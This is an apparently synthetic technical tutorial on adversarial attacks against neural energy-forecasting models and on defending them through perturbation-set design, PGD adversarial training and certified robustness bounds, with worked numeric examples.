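# Adversarial training and certified robustness for energy time-series forecasting models

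## How altered inputs move an energy forecast and what robustness means

An energy forecasting model takes a window of past readings, usually with weather and calendar data, and predicts electricity demand (the load) or wind or solar output for a range of future hours. Grid operators use load forecasts to decide which power stations to start up, mostly a day ahead, and traders and large industrial buyers plan around similar forecasts. A forecast that is too low may leave the operator with too few generators running at the evening peak, while one that is too high leads to paying for generators that weren't needed.

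Neural networks do much of today's energy forecasting, and researchers have mostly judged them by their accuracy on ordinary data. Robustness is how little a forecast moves when someone has tampered with the inputs, and a very accurate model can still do badly on it.

### What forecasters read and predict

Load forecasters typically train on past load, weather, and time indicators such as hour and weekday (*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, 2025). Wind forecasters use recent output and predicted wind speeds, and solar forecasters use similar inputs, with sunshine and cloud instead of wind. Input windows and forecast horizons vary considerably. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) trained a model that uses 84 hours of data to predict the next 12 for a single electricity customer. Much of the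 weather data comes from outside services that the operator doesn't control.

At each time step in the window, a recurrent network combines the new readings with a hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from earlier steps, to compute an updated state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates, learned factors between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory is kept and how much of the new reading is added. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) used two LSTMs in sequence for single wind farms. The first compresses the last 12 hours of measured output into a state. The second starts from that state and uses predicted wind speeds to forecast the next eight hours in order. A false reading anywhere in the 12 hours can therefore affect the forecast for all eight.

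A convolutional network (CNN) slides small grids of weights (filters) across its input and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. Later layers combine the matches, and a final layer turns them into numbers. The CNN in Kortmann and Cramer (2026), *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, forecasts prices from load, wind and solar forecasts made by others, plus the previous day's prices. It has two filter layers and one linear layer, and forecasts all 24 hourly prices at once. The CNN that Heinrich and colleagues used for all of Germany reads maps of predicted wind speed for the five hours leading up to the hour being forecast. Each map has 100 by 85 grid points, so one hour's forecast uses 42,500 input numbers.

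A transformer cuts the window into patches. *Patch-Level Tokenization with CNN Encoders and Attention for Improved Transformer Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) splits 160 quarter-hourly meter readings into 20 two-hour patches of eight readings each. The network turns each patch into a vector. For every patch, an operation called attention then computes weights over the other patches and uses them to combine those patches' vectors. This lets distant hours influence each other directly, without passing through a long chain of hidden states. Veluru, Marella and Erukude (2026), in *From ARIMA to Attention*, got their best 24-hour forecasts from a transformer on hourly load from PJM, a large US grid operator. Whether transformers generally beat LSTMs at short horizons is still an open empirical question, according to *Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*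 (2026). Some recent work uses large pretrained models that can forecast a user's load with little or no training on that user's data. Some of these models are trained on time series from many fields, and others are adapted from language models. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, study attacks on three of them.

### Measuring the error

Three error measures appear throughout the literature. Here yᵢ is the true value in hour i, ŷᵢ is the forecast, and n is the number of hours.

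- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|
- Root mean square error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²]
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / |yᵢ|

RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does. A forecast that is off by 100, 100, 100 and 500 MW over four hours has an MAE of 200 MW and an RMSE of about 265 MW. MAPE allows comparison between a small grid and a large one, but it becomes extremely large when the true value is near zero and undefined when it is zero, as solar output is every night. Wind researchers commonly state RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity instead.

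### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model's output goes wrong. For a forecaster f with input window x, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S,

where L is an error measure, y is the true outcome and S is the perturbation set, meaning all the changes the attacker is allowed. (Choosing S sensibly is a problem of its own.)

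Before anyone had computed adversarial inputs for load forecasters, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, multiplied entries in the load history by random factors. All four of their models failed once the tampering grew large. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, then used gradients to choose the changes. Their recurrent network forecast the energy use of a simulated office building with a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 5.29%. Changes averaging 0.35% in the temperature inputs and 2.44% in the occupancy inputs raised the error to 25.90%.

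Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) brought the problem to whole grids in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. They trained three networks on hourly Swiss load from 2015 to 2017 and altered only the temperature inputs. They simulated two attackers who didn't know the model's parameters. One trained a substitute model on the same data and attacked that, and the other queried the real model and estimated its gradients from the outputs. Altering temperatures by at most 4 °F (about 2.2 °C) raised MAPE from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. Even a 1 °F change moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, on a system whose load ranges from 6,500 to 9,500 MW.

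They also fed the falsified forecasts into a simulated day-ahead schedule. Over ten weeks, attacks that lowered the forecast led to load shedding (cutting off customers) on 27% to 31% of days. That figure deserves some caution because the simulated grid had only seven generators and no transmission lines. They describe the work as the first to examine the security of load forecasting in power system operations. Given the work of Luo and colleagues, that is true only on a narrow reading, but the forecast errors are hard to dismiss because the models were good by the usual standard.

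### A case simple enough to solve by hand

Suppose a day-ahead load forecast for some hour is 0.7 times yesterday's load in that hour, plus 0.3 times last week's, plus 60 MW for every °C above 20 °C or minus 60 MW for every °C below. With 8,000 MW yesterday, 7,800 MW last week and 22 °C expected, the forecast is 5,600 + 2,340 + 120 = 8,060 MW.

Now let each load reading be wrong by up to 50 MW and the temperature by up to 0.5 °C. The worst an attacker can do is push every input to its limit in the direction that raises the forecast, or every input in the direction that lowers it. The forecast then moves by

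0.7·50 + 0.3·50 + 60·0.5 = 35 + 15 + 30 = 80 MW,

so it stays between 7,980 and 8,140 MW. In general, a linear forecast with weights wᵢ and input limits εᵢ can move by exactly Σ |wᵢ| εᵢ and no further. This is already a certificate, a proof that covers every allowed input. It is also the same 80 MW on every day of the year.

The sum also shows why deliberate errors do more damage than accidental ones. If the three errors had full size but random signs, they would partly cancel, and the typical (root mean square) shift would be about 48 MW. With n equally weighted inputs, the worst case grows in proportion to n, while the random case grows only with √n. The gap could be very large for a network that reads 42,500 wind speeds. The German wind CNN of Heinrich and colleagues showed a similar gap in practice. Its RMSE was 5.24% of installed capacity on clean data and 5.22% under random noise, but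 46.18% under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly uses the model's slopes to adjust the inputs within the same limits.

The same formula can fail for a deep network, because the effect of an input change can depend on the starting value and the direction of the change. Suppose the temperature in the example matters only above 20 °C, where air conditioning starts, so that the last term becomes 60·max(0, T − 20). At 25 °C, a half-degree change still moves the forecast by 30 MW in either direction. At 19.8 °C the slope is zero, so a calculation from slopes gives a temperature risk of zero. But a half-degree increase to 20.3 °C adds 18 MW, while a half-degree decrease has no effect.

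That max function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the standard building block of many networks, and a real forecaster uses thousands of them. Each is on or off depending on the input, and each on-off pattern has its own linear formula. Twenty units allow up to about a million patterns, and an attacker's perturbation may switch the network from one pattern to another. LSTMs and transformers add a further difficulty because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the effect of one false reading depends on all the others. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) point out in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* that finding the exact worst case for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method avoids explosive running times in general. People therefore either search for bad inputs or prove bounds that overshoot the true worst case.

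### Three things people mean by "robust"

Empirical robustness, the weakest claim, means that a model's error stays low under the attacks that have been tried. An attack finds one bad input, but others may cause larger errors. Anderson and colleagues say researchers turned to proofs of robustness because of an "arms race" in which new attacks kept defeating published defences.

A deterministic certificate is a proof that bounds the model's output for every input in the perturbation set, without relying on sampling or chance. The bound is usually loose. For example, if an attack on one input window moves the forecast by 150 MW and a certificate limits the movement to 400 MW, both results are correct, and the true worst case lies between them.

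The remaining kind of certificate holds with a stated statistical confidence. It comes from randomized smoothing, which replaces the model with a summary of its outputs on many noisy copies of the input. The bound in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) is exact if one knows certain averages of the noisy outputs, but in practice one has to estimate them from samples, and the estimate can fail with a small probability α. This α is the risk that the certificate is wrong, not the probability of an attack. With α = 0.001 and one certificate an hour, an operator should be prepared for up to about nine false certificates a year.

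All three claims depend on the perturbation set, so a proof that covers small errors in each reading does not cover an attacker who shifts a whole afternoon of readings. Shi and colleagues criticize randomized smoothing for energy data on these grounds.

### Choosing a tolerance

Most of the theory grew up around classifiers, where there is a label to preserve. If a network sorts voltage signals into normal and faulty, it is robust at a given signal when no allowed change flips the answer. A forecast has no label. Nearly any change to the input moves it a little, and nobody minds if 8,060 MW becomes 8,061 MW. Someone therefore has to pick a tolerance τ and call the forecaster robust at x when

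|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every x′ in the perturbation set around x.

τ has to be set according to how the forecast is used, because no theorem supplies it. In the Swiss simulation, Chen and colleagues had the operator hold reserve generation equal to 3% of forecast demand, or between 195 and 285 MW. That reserve could cover an 80 MW shift in the forecast but not a 500 MW one. Not all of it is available for such shifts, because it also has to absorb the forecaster's ordinary errors. A single threshold in megawatts also doesn't account for the direction of the shift. Kortmann and Cramer ran manipulated price forecasts through factory scheduling problems and found that the harm depended on the manipulation's direction as well as its size.

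### Stability and accuracy

The inequality above is a stability guarantee. It limits how far the forecast moves from its clean value and does not involve the true outcome y. A model that always forecasts 8,000 MW satisfies it with τ = 0 for every perturbation set, but it is useless, since on the Swiss system it would be wrong by up to 1,500 MW.

Milder versions of the same trade are more tempting. Deleting the temperature term from the linear example cuts the worst-case shift from 80 to 50 MW, but the forecast then no longer responds to heatwaves. A model needs some sensitivity to its inputs to forecast accurately. Heinrich and colleagues estimate from the power curve of a common turbine that the wind-speed changes they allowed (about 0.5 m/s) should never alter output by more than 10% of rated power. The model's 46% error under attack is far more than a correct response to wind could produce,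 so much of its sensitivity could be removed without losing the useful part.

An accuracy guarantee limits the distance to the true outcome, and one line connects it to stability. For any altered input x′ in the perturbation set,

|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ clean error + certified shift.

By the triangle inequality, a forecast's error under attack is at most its clean error plus the certified shift. If the linear forecaster misses by 120 MW on clean data and its certified shift is 80 MW, it misses by at most 200 MW under attack. This bound is exact because an attacker can shift the forecast in either direction and will choose the one that increases the error. For a network with a loose certificate, the bound will exceed the largest error an attacker can cause. The same reasoning applies to averages, so MAE under attack is at most clean MAE plus the average certified shift.

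Of the two terms, only the certified shift can be computed in advance, from the network and the input window. Tomorrow's clean error depends on tomorrow's load, so past test results can only estimate it. In live use, the operator has only the received window, which may have been altered. If any alteration stayed within symmetric limits, such as ±50 MW per reading, the clean window lies within the same limits around the received one, so a certificate computed around the received window covers the forecast that the clean data would have given.

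## Choosing the input changes to defend against

Every robustness claim depends on its perturbation set, so developers have to define that set before training starts. They need to decide which inputs can change, what kind of limit applies to the changes, and how large that limit is in units an operator would recognize.

### Which inputs can be altered

Calendar inputs are easy to rule out, because an operator can check the date. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (Xu and Teng, 2023) keeps month, date and time fixed and lets the attacker change only the model's six weather inputs. Formally, the perturbation δᵢ is 0 for every calendar input i.

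Weather inputs from outside services are more exposed than load readings, which the operator collects through its own control system. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* limits its attacks to the weather inputs. Tampering can also occur before data reaches the weather service. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) cites work by Imgrund and colleagues, who misdirected weather forecasts with changes equivalent to tampering with a single satellite. The weather service would then unknowingly pass false forecasts to the energy forecaster.

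Leaving the load history out of the set assumes that the operator's own network is fully secure. A more cautious set includes it, perhaps with a tighter limit. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor et al., 2026) uses household power data and assumes that an attacker can reach only a recent stretch of readings, since archives are usually kept in secured systems and forecasts are issued in real time. Even so, if a model uses the last 168 hours of readings, one false hourly reading stays in its input for a week of forecasts.

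### The form of the limit

The most common set caps each reading separately:

|δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input i.

This suits an attacker who controls a whole data feed and wants every value to look normal. A Euclidean limit caps the window as a whole:

√(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ R.

Under a Euclidean limit, the attacker can concentrate the entire allowed change on one reading or spread it thinly over all of them. Real tampering rarely follows such a rule. The limit matters mainly because randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise produces proofs of robustness to changes within it.

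An attacker may instead reach only a few readings but change those a lot. A limit on the number of altered readings is no use alone, since it would let a single reading take any value at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, therefore combine two limits in their tests of six large pretrained forecasting models. For a window of L time steps, their set is

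{δ : at most rL of the δᵢ are nonzero, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i},

where r is the fraction of steps that may change. For a linear forecaster the worst case is easy to find: add up the largest effects until the allowance runs out. In the earlier example the three inputs could move the forecast by 35, 30 and 15 MW, so an attacker who can alter one input shifts it by 35 MW, and one who can alter two shifts it by 65 MW.

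When the forecasting model is a neural network, choosing which input steps to alter requires a separate search, and there are about 10³⁰ ways to pick a quarter of the steps in a 128-step window. Zhang and colleagues computed how sensitive their attack objective was to each step and recorded the 25 most sensitive steps. These tended to be close to the start of the forecast, so by default their attack alters only the last rL steps of the window.

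Changing only certain positions in the input window is a sensible shortcut for an attack, but it is risky for a defence to cover only those positions. Moirai, one of the models tested, was sensitive at particular positions across datasets, perhaps because of how it divides the window into patches. A load forecaster that relies on the same hour last week could be most vulnerable to changes at the oldest end of its window. A robustness proof should therefore cover changes at any position.

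The wording of a sparse limit also matters. The attack in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* reselects the n most sensitive entries at every step of its search. As written, this limits how many entries change per step, so the total can exceed n.

Readings can also go missing, through a fault or because someone blocks them. The operator then fills the gap, and the model receives

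x′ᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)cᵢ, with each mᵢ equal to 0 or 1 and at most β of them 0,

where cᵢ is the operator's substitute value. Xu and Teng, who studied this set for load forecasting, used either zero or the average as the substitute. There is no ε here, because the size of the change depends on the operator's own rule. Suppose someone blocks the 22 °C temperature in the linear example. If the operator fills in an annual average of 12 °C, the forecast drops by 600 MW. If the operator uses yesterday's 21 °C instead, it drops by 60 MW. With six weather inputs there are only 64 patterns of missing values, so one can simply try them all.

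### From scaled units to megawatts

People usually scale inputs before training, so readers need to convert a paper's ε back to the original units to judge its size. Suppose a load forecaster reads 168 hourly values, divided by their standard deviation, and each value can change by up to ε = 0.05. If hourly load has a standard deviation of 800 MW, which would be plausible for the Swiss system described earlier, 0.05 is 40 MW, or half a percent of an 8,000 MW load.

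The Euclidean size of such a change is largest when every reading moves by the full amount:

√(168 · 0.05²) = 0.05 · √168 ≈ 0.65.

If each of n readings can change by at most ε, the smallest Euclidean radius that covers every possible combination of changes is ε√n. With a cap of 0.05, if at most a quarter of the readings (42 of the 168) can change, the radius falls to 0.05 · √42 ≈ 0.32.

So a certificate for R = 0.65 covers every window in the per-reading set, but it also covers many windows outside it. This radius corresponds to about 518 MW, and the Euclidean set includes windows in which a single reading is wrong by that full amount, 13 times the cap. Covering those extra windows can make the bound looser.

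How much looser the Euclidean bound is depends on the model. In the linear example, with each input measured in multiples of its own limit, the per-reading worst case is 80 MW. The enclosing Euclidean set has radius √3, which gives a bound of √3 · √(35² + 15² + 30²) ≈ 84 MW. The gap is small because the three effects are of similar size. For a forecaster that used only one of its 168 readings, the Euclidean bound would be about 13 times the per-reading worst case.

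Conversely, a Euclidean certificate of radius R covers simultaneous changes to all n readings only up to R/√n each. For 168 readings, a radius of 0.25 covers changes of up to 0.019 per reading, or about 15 MW.

For weather maps, converting a cap on each value to a Euclidean radius allows unrealistic changes. The German model of Heinrich and colleagues takes 42,500 wind speeds as input, and they cap the change to each at 0.5 m/s, or 0.15 standard deviations. The corresponding Euclidean radius is 0.15 · √42,500 ≈ 31 standard deviations, which allows an error of about 100 m/s at a single grid point, far larger than any error a forecaster needs to defend against.

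Papers scale their inputs differently, so the same ε may describe very different changes. Xu and Teng scale their weather inputs to between 0 and 1 and call changes above 0.2 unrealistic. If temperatures in the training data span 40 °C, a change of 0.2 is 8 °C, which seems a lenient limit.

Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input window rather than the expected standard deviation. Variance has squared units, so taken literally, the size of the allowed change depends on whether load is measured in kilowatts or megawatts. Variance and standard deviation are equal if the window is scaled to a variance of 1. With that scaling, the ε values behind their main results, 0.25 to 1, would correspond to 200 to 800 MW on the system above. They describe the perturbations as subtle, but few operators would consider an 800 MW error in a load reading subtle.

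### Too small, or too large

A set of input changes smaller than everyday errors is of little use. If the temperature forecast is commonly wrong by 1 °C, a proof for ±0.1 °C doesn't cover ordinary forecast errors, let alone deliberate tampering.

Enlarging the set of input changes is not always safer, because a large enough set includes changes that should alter the forecast. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found the same problem in image classifiers. Networks trained to withstand changes of limited size were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes that altered the true label.

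*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) relates this to ε*, the distance from an image to the nearest point where its true label changes. A model that is robust only over a shorter distance can still be fooled by changes that leave the true label the same, but making it robust beyond ε* means it will keep its old answer for some images whose true label has changed.

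A load forecast has no such boundary, because the right answer drifts gradually with the weather. The cost is still easy to work out. Take two days that differ only in temperature, 20 °C and 25 °C, and suppose the true loads differ by 5 · 60 = 300 MW. Now require the forecast to stay within τ = 100 MW for any temperature change up to 5 °C. The two forecasts can then differ by at most 100 MW, so the errors on the two days add up to at least 200 MW. The model must miss by 100 MW or more on one of them, with nobody attacking. (A falsified 25 °C leaves the true load where it was, of course, but the model's input is the same either way.)

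With a sensitivity of 60 MW per °C and a tolerance of 100 MW, any temperature limit above about 1.7 °C forces errors of this kind. Heinrich and colleagues base their power-curve limit on similar reasoning.

### Inputs that could not occur

A set of the right size can still contain physically impossible values. If a solar forecaster receives a sunlight reading of 20 W/m² at dawn and the cap on changes is 50 W/m², the plain per-reading set runs from −30 to 70 W/m², but sunlight can't be negative. Cutting the set off at zero makes it no harder to work with, since each input still has a simple range.

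Jumps from hour to hour take more work. With a cap of ±2 °C, a steady 15 °C can turn into 13, 17, 13, 17 °C, which no weather station would plausibly record. An extra limit removes such patterns:

|x′ₜ − x′ₜ₋₁| ≤ ρ for every hour t,

where ρ is the largest believable hourly change. Methods based on linear programming can use this limit directly. Methods that carry a separate range for each input can't, so they go on defending against the zigzags.

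A robustness proof that includes impossible inputs is still valid, because it also covers the possible ones, but its bound is looser. An attack test that uses impossible inputs overstates the danger. Training against them lowers accuracy to protect the model from data that any basic check would reject.

Weather maps are harder still because values at neighbouring points must be consistent with each other. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) compares its altered inputs with the ranges observed across 285 tropical cyclones, one variable at a time. That comparison can't detect a map whose values are individually normal but inconsistent with their neighbours. *FABLE* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an altered map should keep the original's correlations in space and time. It measures spatial correlation with Moran's I, a statistic that is high when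 neighbouring points have similar values.

In *Forecasting Fails* (2025), an attack with a smoothness term blended into the map, while one without it left a clearly visible patch. The term is a penalty, so it discourages rough maps but doesn't rule them out. Penalties help generate realistic training inputs, but they don't define a set that a proof could cover. The approach in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* has the same limitation. It uses the generative weather model GenCast to produce physically plausible changes, which may be more realistic than anything a cap allows, but no short formula describes all of them.

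A practical compromise is to define the set of input changes by the checks the operator runs, such as caps, valid ranges, limits on hourly jumps, and perhaps limits on differences between neighbouring grid points. Inputs that fail a check never reach the forecaster, so the proof only has to cover inputs that pass. A certificate computed around the received window still covers the clean window if the clean window would also have passed the checks.

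This only works if the checks run in live use and a fallback forecast is available when an input fails them. A real cold front can break a limit on hourly jumps, and that may be just when the operator most needs a forecast. The checks can also miss tampering with the observations behind a weather forecast, because the resulting maps may be smooth, physically consistent and wrong. In that case, only the size limit restricts how wrong they can be.

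### Shifts in time

Point-by-point limits handle timing errors badly. Suppose load sits at 6,500 MW for two hours, climbs by 500 MW an hour to 8,500 MW and stays there for another hour, but a clock fault makes the recorded climb one hour late. Four readings are wrong by 500 MW each. The Euclidean distance between the true and recorded series is 1,000 MW, about twice the 518 MW radius above, although the curve has kept its shape.

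Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after letting them stretch and compress in time. It pairs readings of one with readings of the other, from the first pair to the last, moving only forward and skipping none. The distance is that of the best pairing:

DTW(x, x′) = min over all pairings of √(Σ (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)²).

A warping window usually limits how many steps apart two paired readings may be. In the late climb, every reading can be paired with an equal one at most an hour away, so the warping distance is zero.

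Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, prove that the DTW set strictly contains the Euclidean set with the same bound. Containment follows because DTW always allows pairing each reading with its own counterpart, so the best pairing can't give a larger distance than the Euclidean one. They also argue that Euclidean changes can change a series's class, while DTW changes are more likely to preserve it.

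Their evidence comes from classification, where a movement performed slightly late is still the same movement. In forecasting, much of the model's task is to get the timing right. If the morning climb really comes an hour late, the correct forecast for the next hour may be 500 MW lower. Two different windows can also have a DTW distance of zero, so tightening the DTW bound never shrinks the set to the original window alone.

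*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) derives DTW certificates for anomaly detectors from Euclidean ones. Its formula gives a positive DTW radius only when the Euclidean radius exceeds a threshold, which grows with how much the series varies inside the warping window. For the seven-hour climb and a one-hour warping window, that threshold is 500 · √5 ≈ 1,118 MW. For a week with seven such mornings, it would be nearly 3,000 MW. In the paper's experiments, at the default noise level, the share of inputs with a positive radius ranged from 11% to nearly 100%, depending on the data and the detector.

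If the concern is a clock fault, a short list of windows is enough and takes less computation to check. The list contains the received window and two copies, one shifted an hour earlier and one an hour later. The check allows the usual ±40 MW around each window and uses the widest range of forecasts that results.

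## Adversarial training of a forecaster, step by step

Adversarial training fits a forecaster to damaging versions of its training data. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the smallest average error on past windows. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the smallest average worst-case error:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where E is the average over training windows x and their outcomes y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out this min-max objective for image classifiers, and it suits forecasters too if L is squared error. The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds.

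### One training iteration

An iteration starts with a batch of windows and their true outcomes. For each window, the training program searches the perturbation set for a damaging input with projected gradient descent (PGD). From a starting point in the set, it repeats

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(xᵏ), y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each input, whether raising it would increase or reduce the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every input moves up or down by the same step α. If the caps differ between inputs, the steps should differ too. The projection Π replaces a point outside the set with the nearest point inside it.

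With a cap on each reading, the projection clips each value, so anything above xᵢ + εᵢ becomes xᵢ + εᵢ and anything below xᵢ − εᵢ becomes xᵢ − εᵢ. Calendar inputs have a cap of zero, so clipping returns them to their original values. The same step can enforce valid ranges, such as no negative sunlight. With a Euclidean limit, the projection multiplies the whole change by R/√(Σ δᵢ²) whenever its length exceeds R.

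After K steps, the program computes the loss at the final input x′ and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating x′ as a constant. It then updates the weights as in ordinary training and discards the altered windows. The next time the same window comes up, the weights have changed, so the search must start again.

The linear forecaster from the first section predicts 8,060 MW. If the actual load is 7,960 MW, the forecast is 100 MW too high, so the search raises all three inputs to their caps of 8,050 MW, 7,850 MW and 22.5 °C. This increases the forecast to 8,140 MW and the error to 180 MW. The weight update then uses this perturbed window instead of the clean one.

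The steps must be large enough for the search to reach the edge of the set, so Kα has to be at least ε. Heinrich and colleagues used 100 steps of 2ε/100 for their wind forecasters, which lets an input cross from one edge to the other. They chose 100 steps because doubling that number didn't make the attack more successful.

They also started each search from the clean window, because a random start made no significant difference in preliminary tests. A random start can matter for other models. In the earlier example where temperature affects the forecast only above 20 °C, the slope at 19.8 °C is zero, so a search that starts there never moves the temperature. If the forecast is already too high, the search misses 18 MW of extra error. A random start within half a degree has a 30% chance of landing above 20 °C, and the chance of at least one such start in ten passes through the training data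 is 97%. Mądry and colleagues argue in general that one random start per window is enough in training, because the next pass uses a new one.

### Why the gradient at the worst input is the right one

The worst-case loss depends on the weights directly, and also indirectly, because the worst input shifts as the weights change. The update above ignores the indirect part. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization theory, says when this is correct. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) gives the full statement. Write h(θ, δ) for the loss. If the perturbation set is compact (for caps and Euclidean limits, closed and bounded), the gradient of h with respect to θ is continuous, and a single δ* gives the maximum, then

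∇_θ [ max over δ of h(θ, δ) ] = ∇_θ h(θ, δ*).

The indirect part is zero because δ* already maximizes the loss within the attacker's caps. A small shift from δ* gives no first-order increase in the loss, either because the loss is flat there or because a cap prevents the shift.

The condition of a single maximum is easy to break in forecasting. Suppose the linear forecast of 8,060 MW is exactly right. The attacker can then push it 80 MW too high or 80 MW too low, and both are worst cases. An update based on the high forecast lowers the forecast, say by 1 MW. The largest over-forecast falls to 79 MW, but the largest under-forecast rises to 81 MW, so the worst-case error increases. A smaller update would also increase it, but by less.

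*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample of this kind. It contradicts a corollary in the paper by Mądry and colleagues, which states that a step based on the gradient at any one worst input reduces the worst-case loss. The proposed repair combines the gradients from several damaging inputs and uses a further optimization to find the best combination, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. In the 80 MW example, averaging the gradients at the high and low inputs cancels the change to the forecast's overall level, so the update only reduces the weights.

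It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues concede that plain PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's values), and that there is no theoretical explanation for this yet. In a large batch, some forecasts are too high and others too low, so many of the misdirected pushes probably cancel out.

The theorem also assumes that the search has found the maximum. PGD usually stops short of it, so the update reduces the error at an input that wasn't the worst one, and the loss recorded during training understates the true worst case. ReLUs also break the smoothness condition. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, but reports good empirical robustness, at least against the perturbation set used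 in training.

The best evidence that PGD gets close to the maximum loss comes from Mądry and colleagues, who ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Still, their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, classified 50.0% of images correctly under the 7-step search used in training but only 45.8% under a 20-step search. Forecasters may not behave as regularly as these image classifiers did.

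### What happens to a linear forecaster

For a linear model, the inner maximum has a formula, so one can see exactly what adversarial training does. Let r = y − Σ wᵢxᵢ be the clean error, or residual. Changing the inputs by δ turns it into r − Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under per-reading caps, Σ wᵢδᵢ ranges from −P to P, where P = Σ εᵢ|wᵢ| is the worst-case shift from the first section. The attacker picks the end that adds to the existing error, so the worst squared error is

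(|r| + Σ εᵢ|wᵢ|)² = r² + 2|r|P + P².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the general version. For a Euclidean limit, P becomes R·√(Σ wᵢ²).

The r² term is the ordinary training loss. The other two terms penalize the weights of alterable inputs, so training shrinks those weights. An input with a cap of zero carries no penalty, so the model will rely more on such inputs where it can. These penalties closely resemble those in two standard statistical methods, the lasso (which penalizes the sum of absolute weights) and ridge regression (which penalizes the sum of squared weights). On a medical dataset with ten inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training with per-reading caps gave almost the same weights as the lasso.

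A small example shows both the benefit and the drawback of adversarial training. Suppose half of all days are 5 °C above 20 °C and half are 5 °C below. Load changes by 60 MW per °C, and other influences add or subtract 120 MW at random. The forecaster has one weight w, in MW per °C, and an attacker can falsify the temperature by up to 2 °C. Each row of the table gives the weight that minimizes that row's loss.

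| Training | Weight (MW per °C) | Clean RMSE (MW) | Attacked RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Random temperature errors up to ±2 °C | 57 | 121 | 234 |
| Equal mix of clean and adversarial loss | 51 | 128 | 227 |
| Adversarial loss only | 43 | 146 | 223 |

Adversarial training cuts the error under attack by 17 MW but raises the clean error by 26 MW. The clean error rises because the true effect of temperature is 60 MW per °C, and the model now uses only 43. On a 35 °C day, its forecast would be about 250 MW too low even without an attack.

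With a large enough radius, the best weights are all zero, so the model ignores temperature. Ribeiro and colleagues give the exact threshold, which is 5 °C in this example. They also show that when a linear model has more weights than training examples, training with a small enough radius still fits the training data perfectly and only selects the smallest weights that do so.

Within a small radius, a neural network is roughly linear in its inputs, with its local slopes acting as the weights, so adversarial training mostly flattens those slopes. Unlike in a linear model, training can flatten them selectively, only in regions where flatter slopes still fit the data.

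### Choosing the settings

The number of search steps largely determines how long adversarial training takes. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each, so K steps take about K + 1 times the work of ordinary training. A model that normally trains in 20 minutes would need 40 minutes with one step, 2 hours 40 minutes with seven, and almost 34 hours with 100.

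The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of full size ε, is exact for a linear model and adequate for a network that is nearly linear across the perturbation set. It can fail badly with larger sets. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at a large radius overfitted to the one-step examples, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. A developer can check for this by attacking a few hundred windows with one step and then with 20 steps. If the errors are about the same, single-step training is probably good enough, but the check needs repeating during training because the network keeps changing.

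Heinrich and colleagues trained on adversarial examples alone. This follows the min-max objective and still takes some account of clean data, since the worst-case loss is never below the clean loss. The alternative is a weighted loss, (1 − λ) times the clean loss plus λ times the adversarial one. If attacks are rare, most of a forecaster's errors will come from ordinary days, which favors a mix. In the table, the equal mix achieves more than three quarters of the reduction in attacked error that purely adversarial training does, with less than a third of the rise in clean error. Real networks won't reproduce those proportions, but trying several values of λ is easy and worthwhile.

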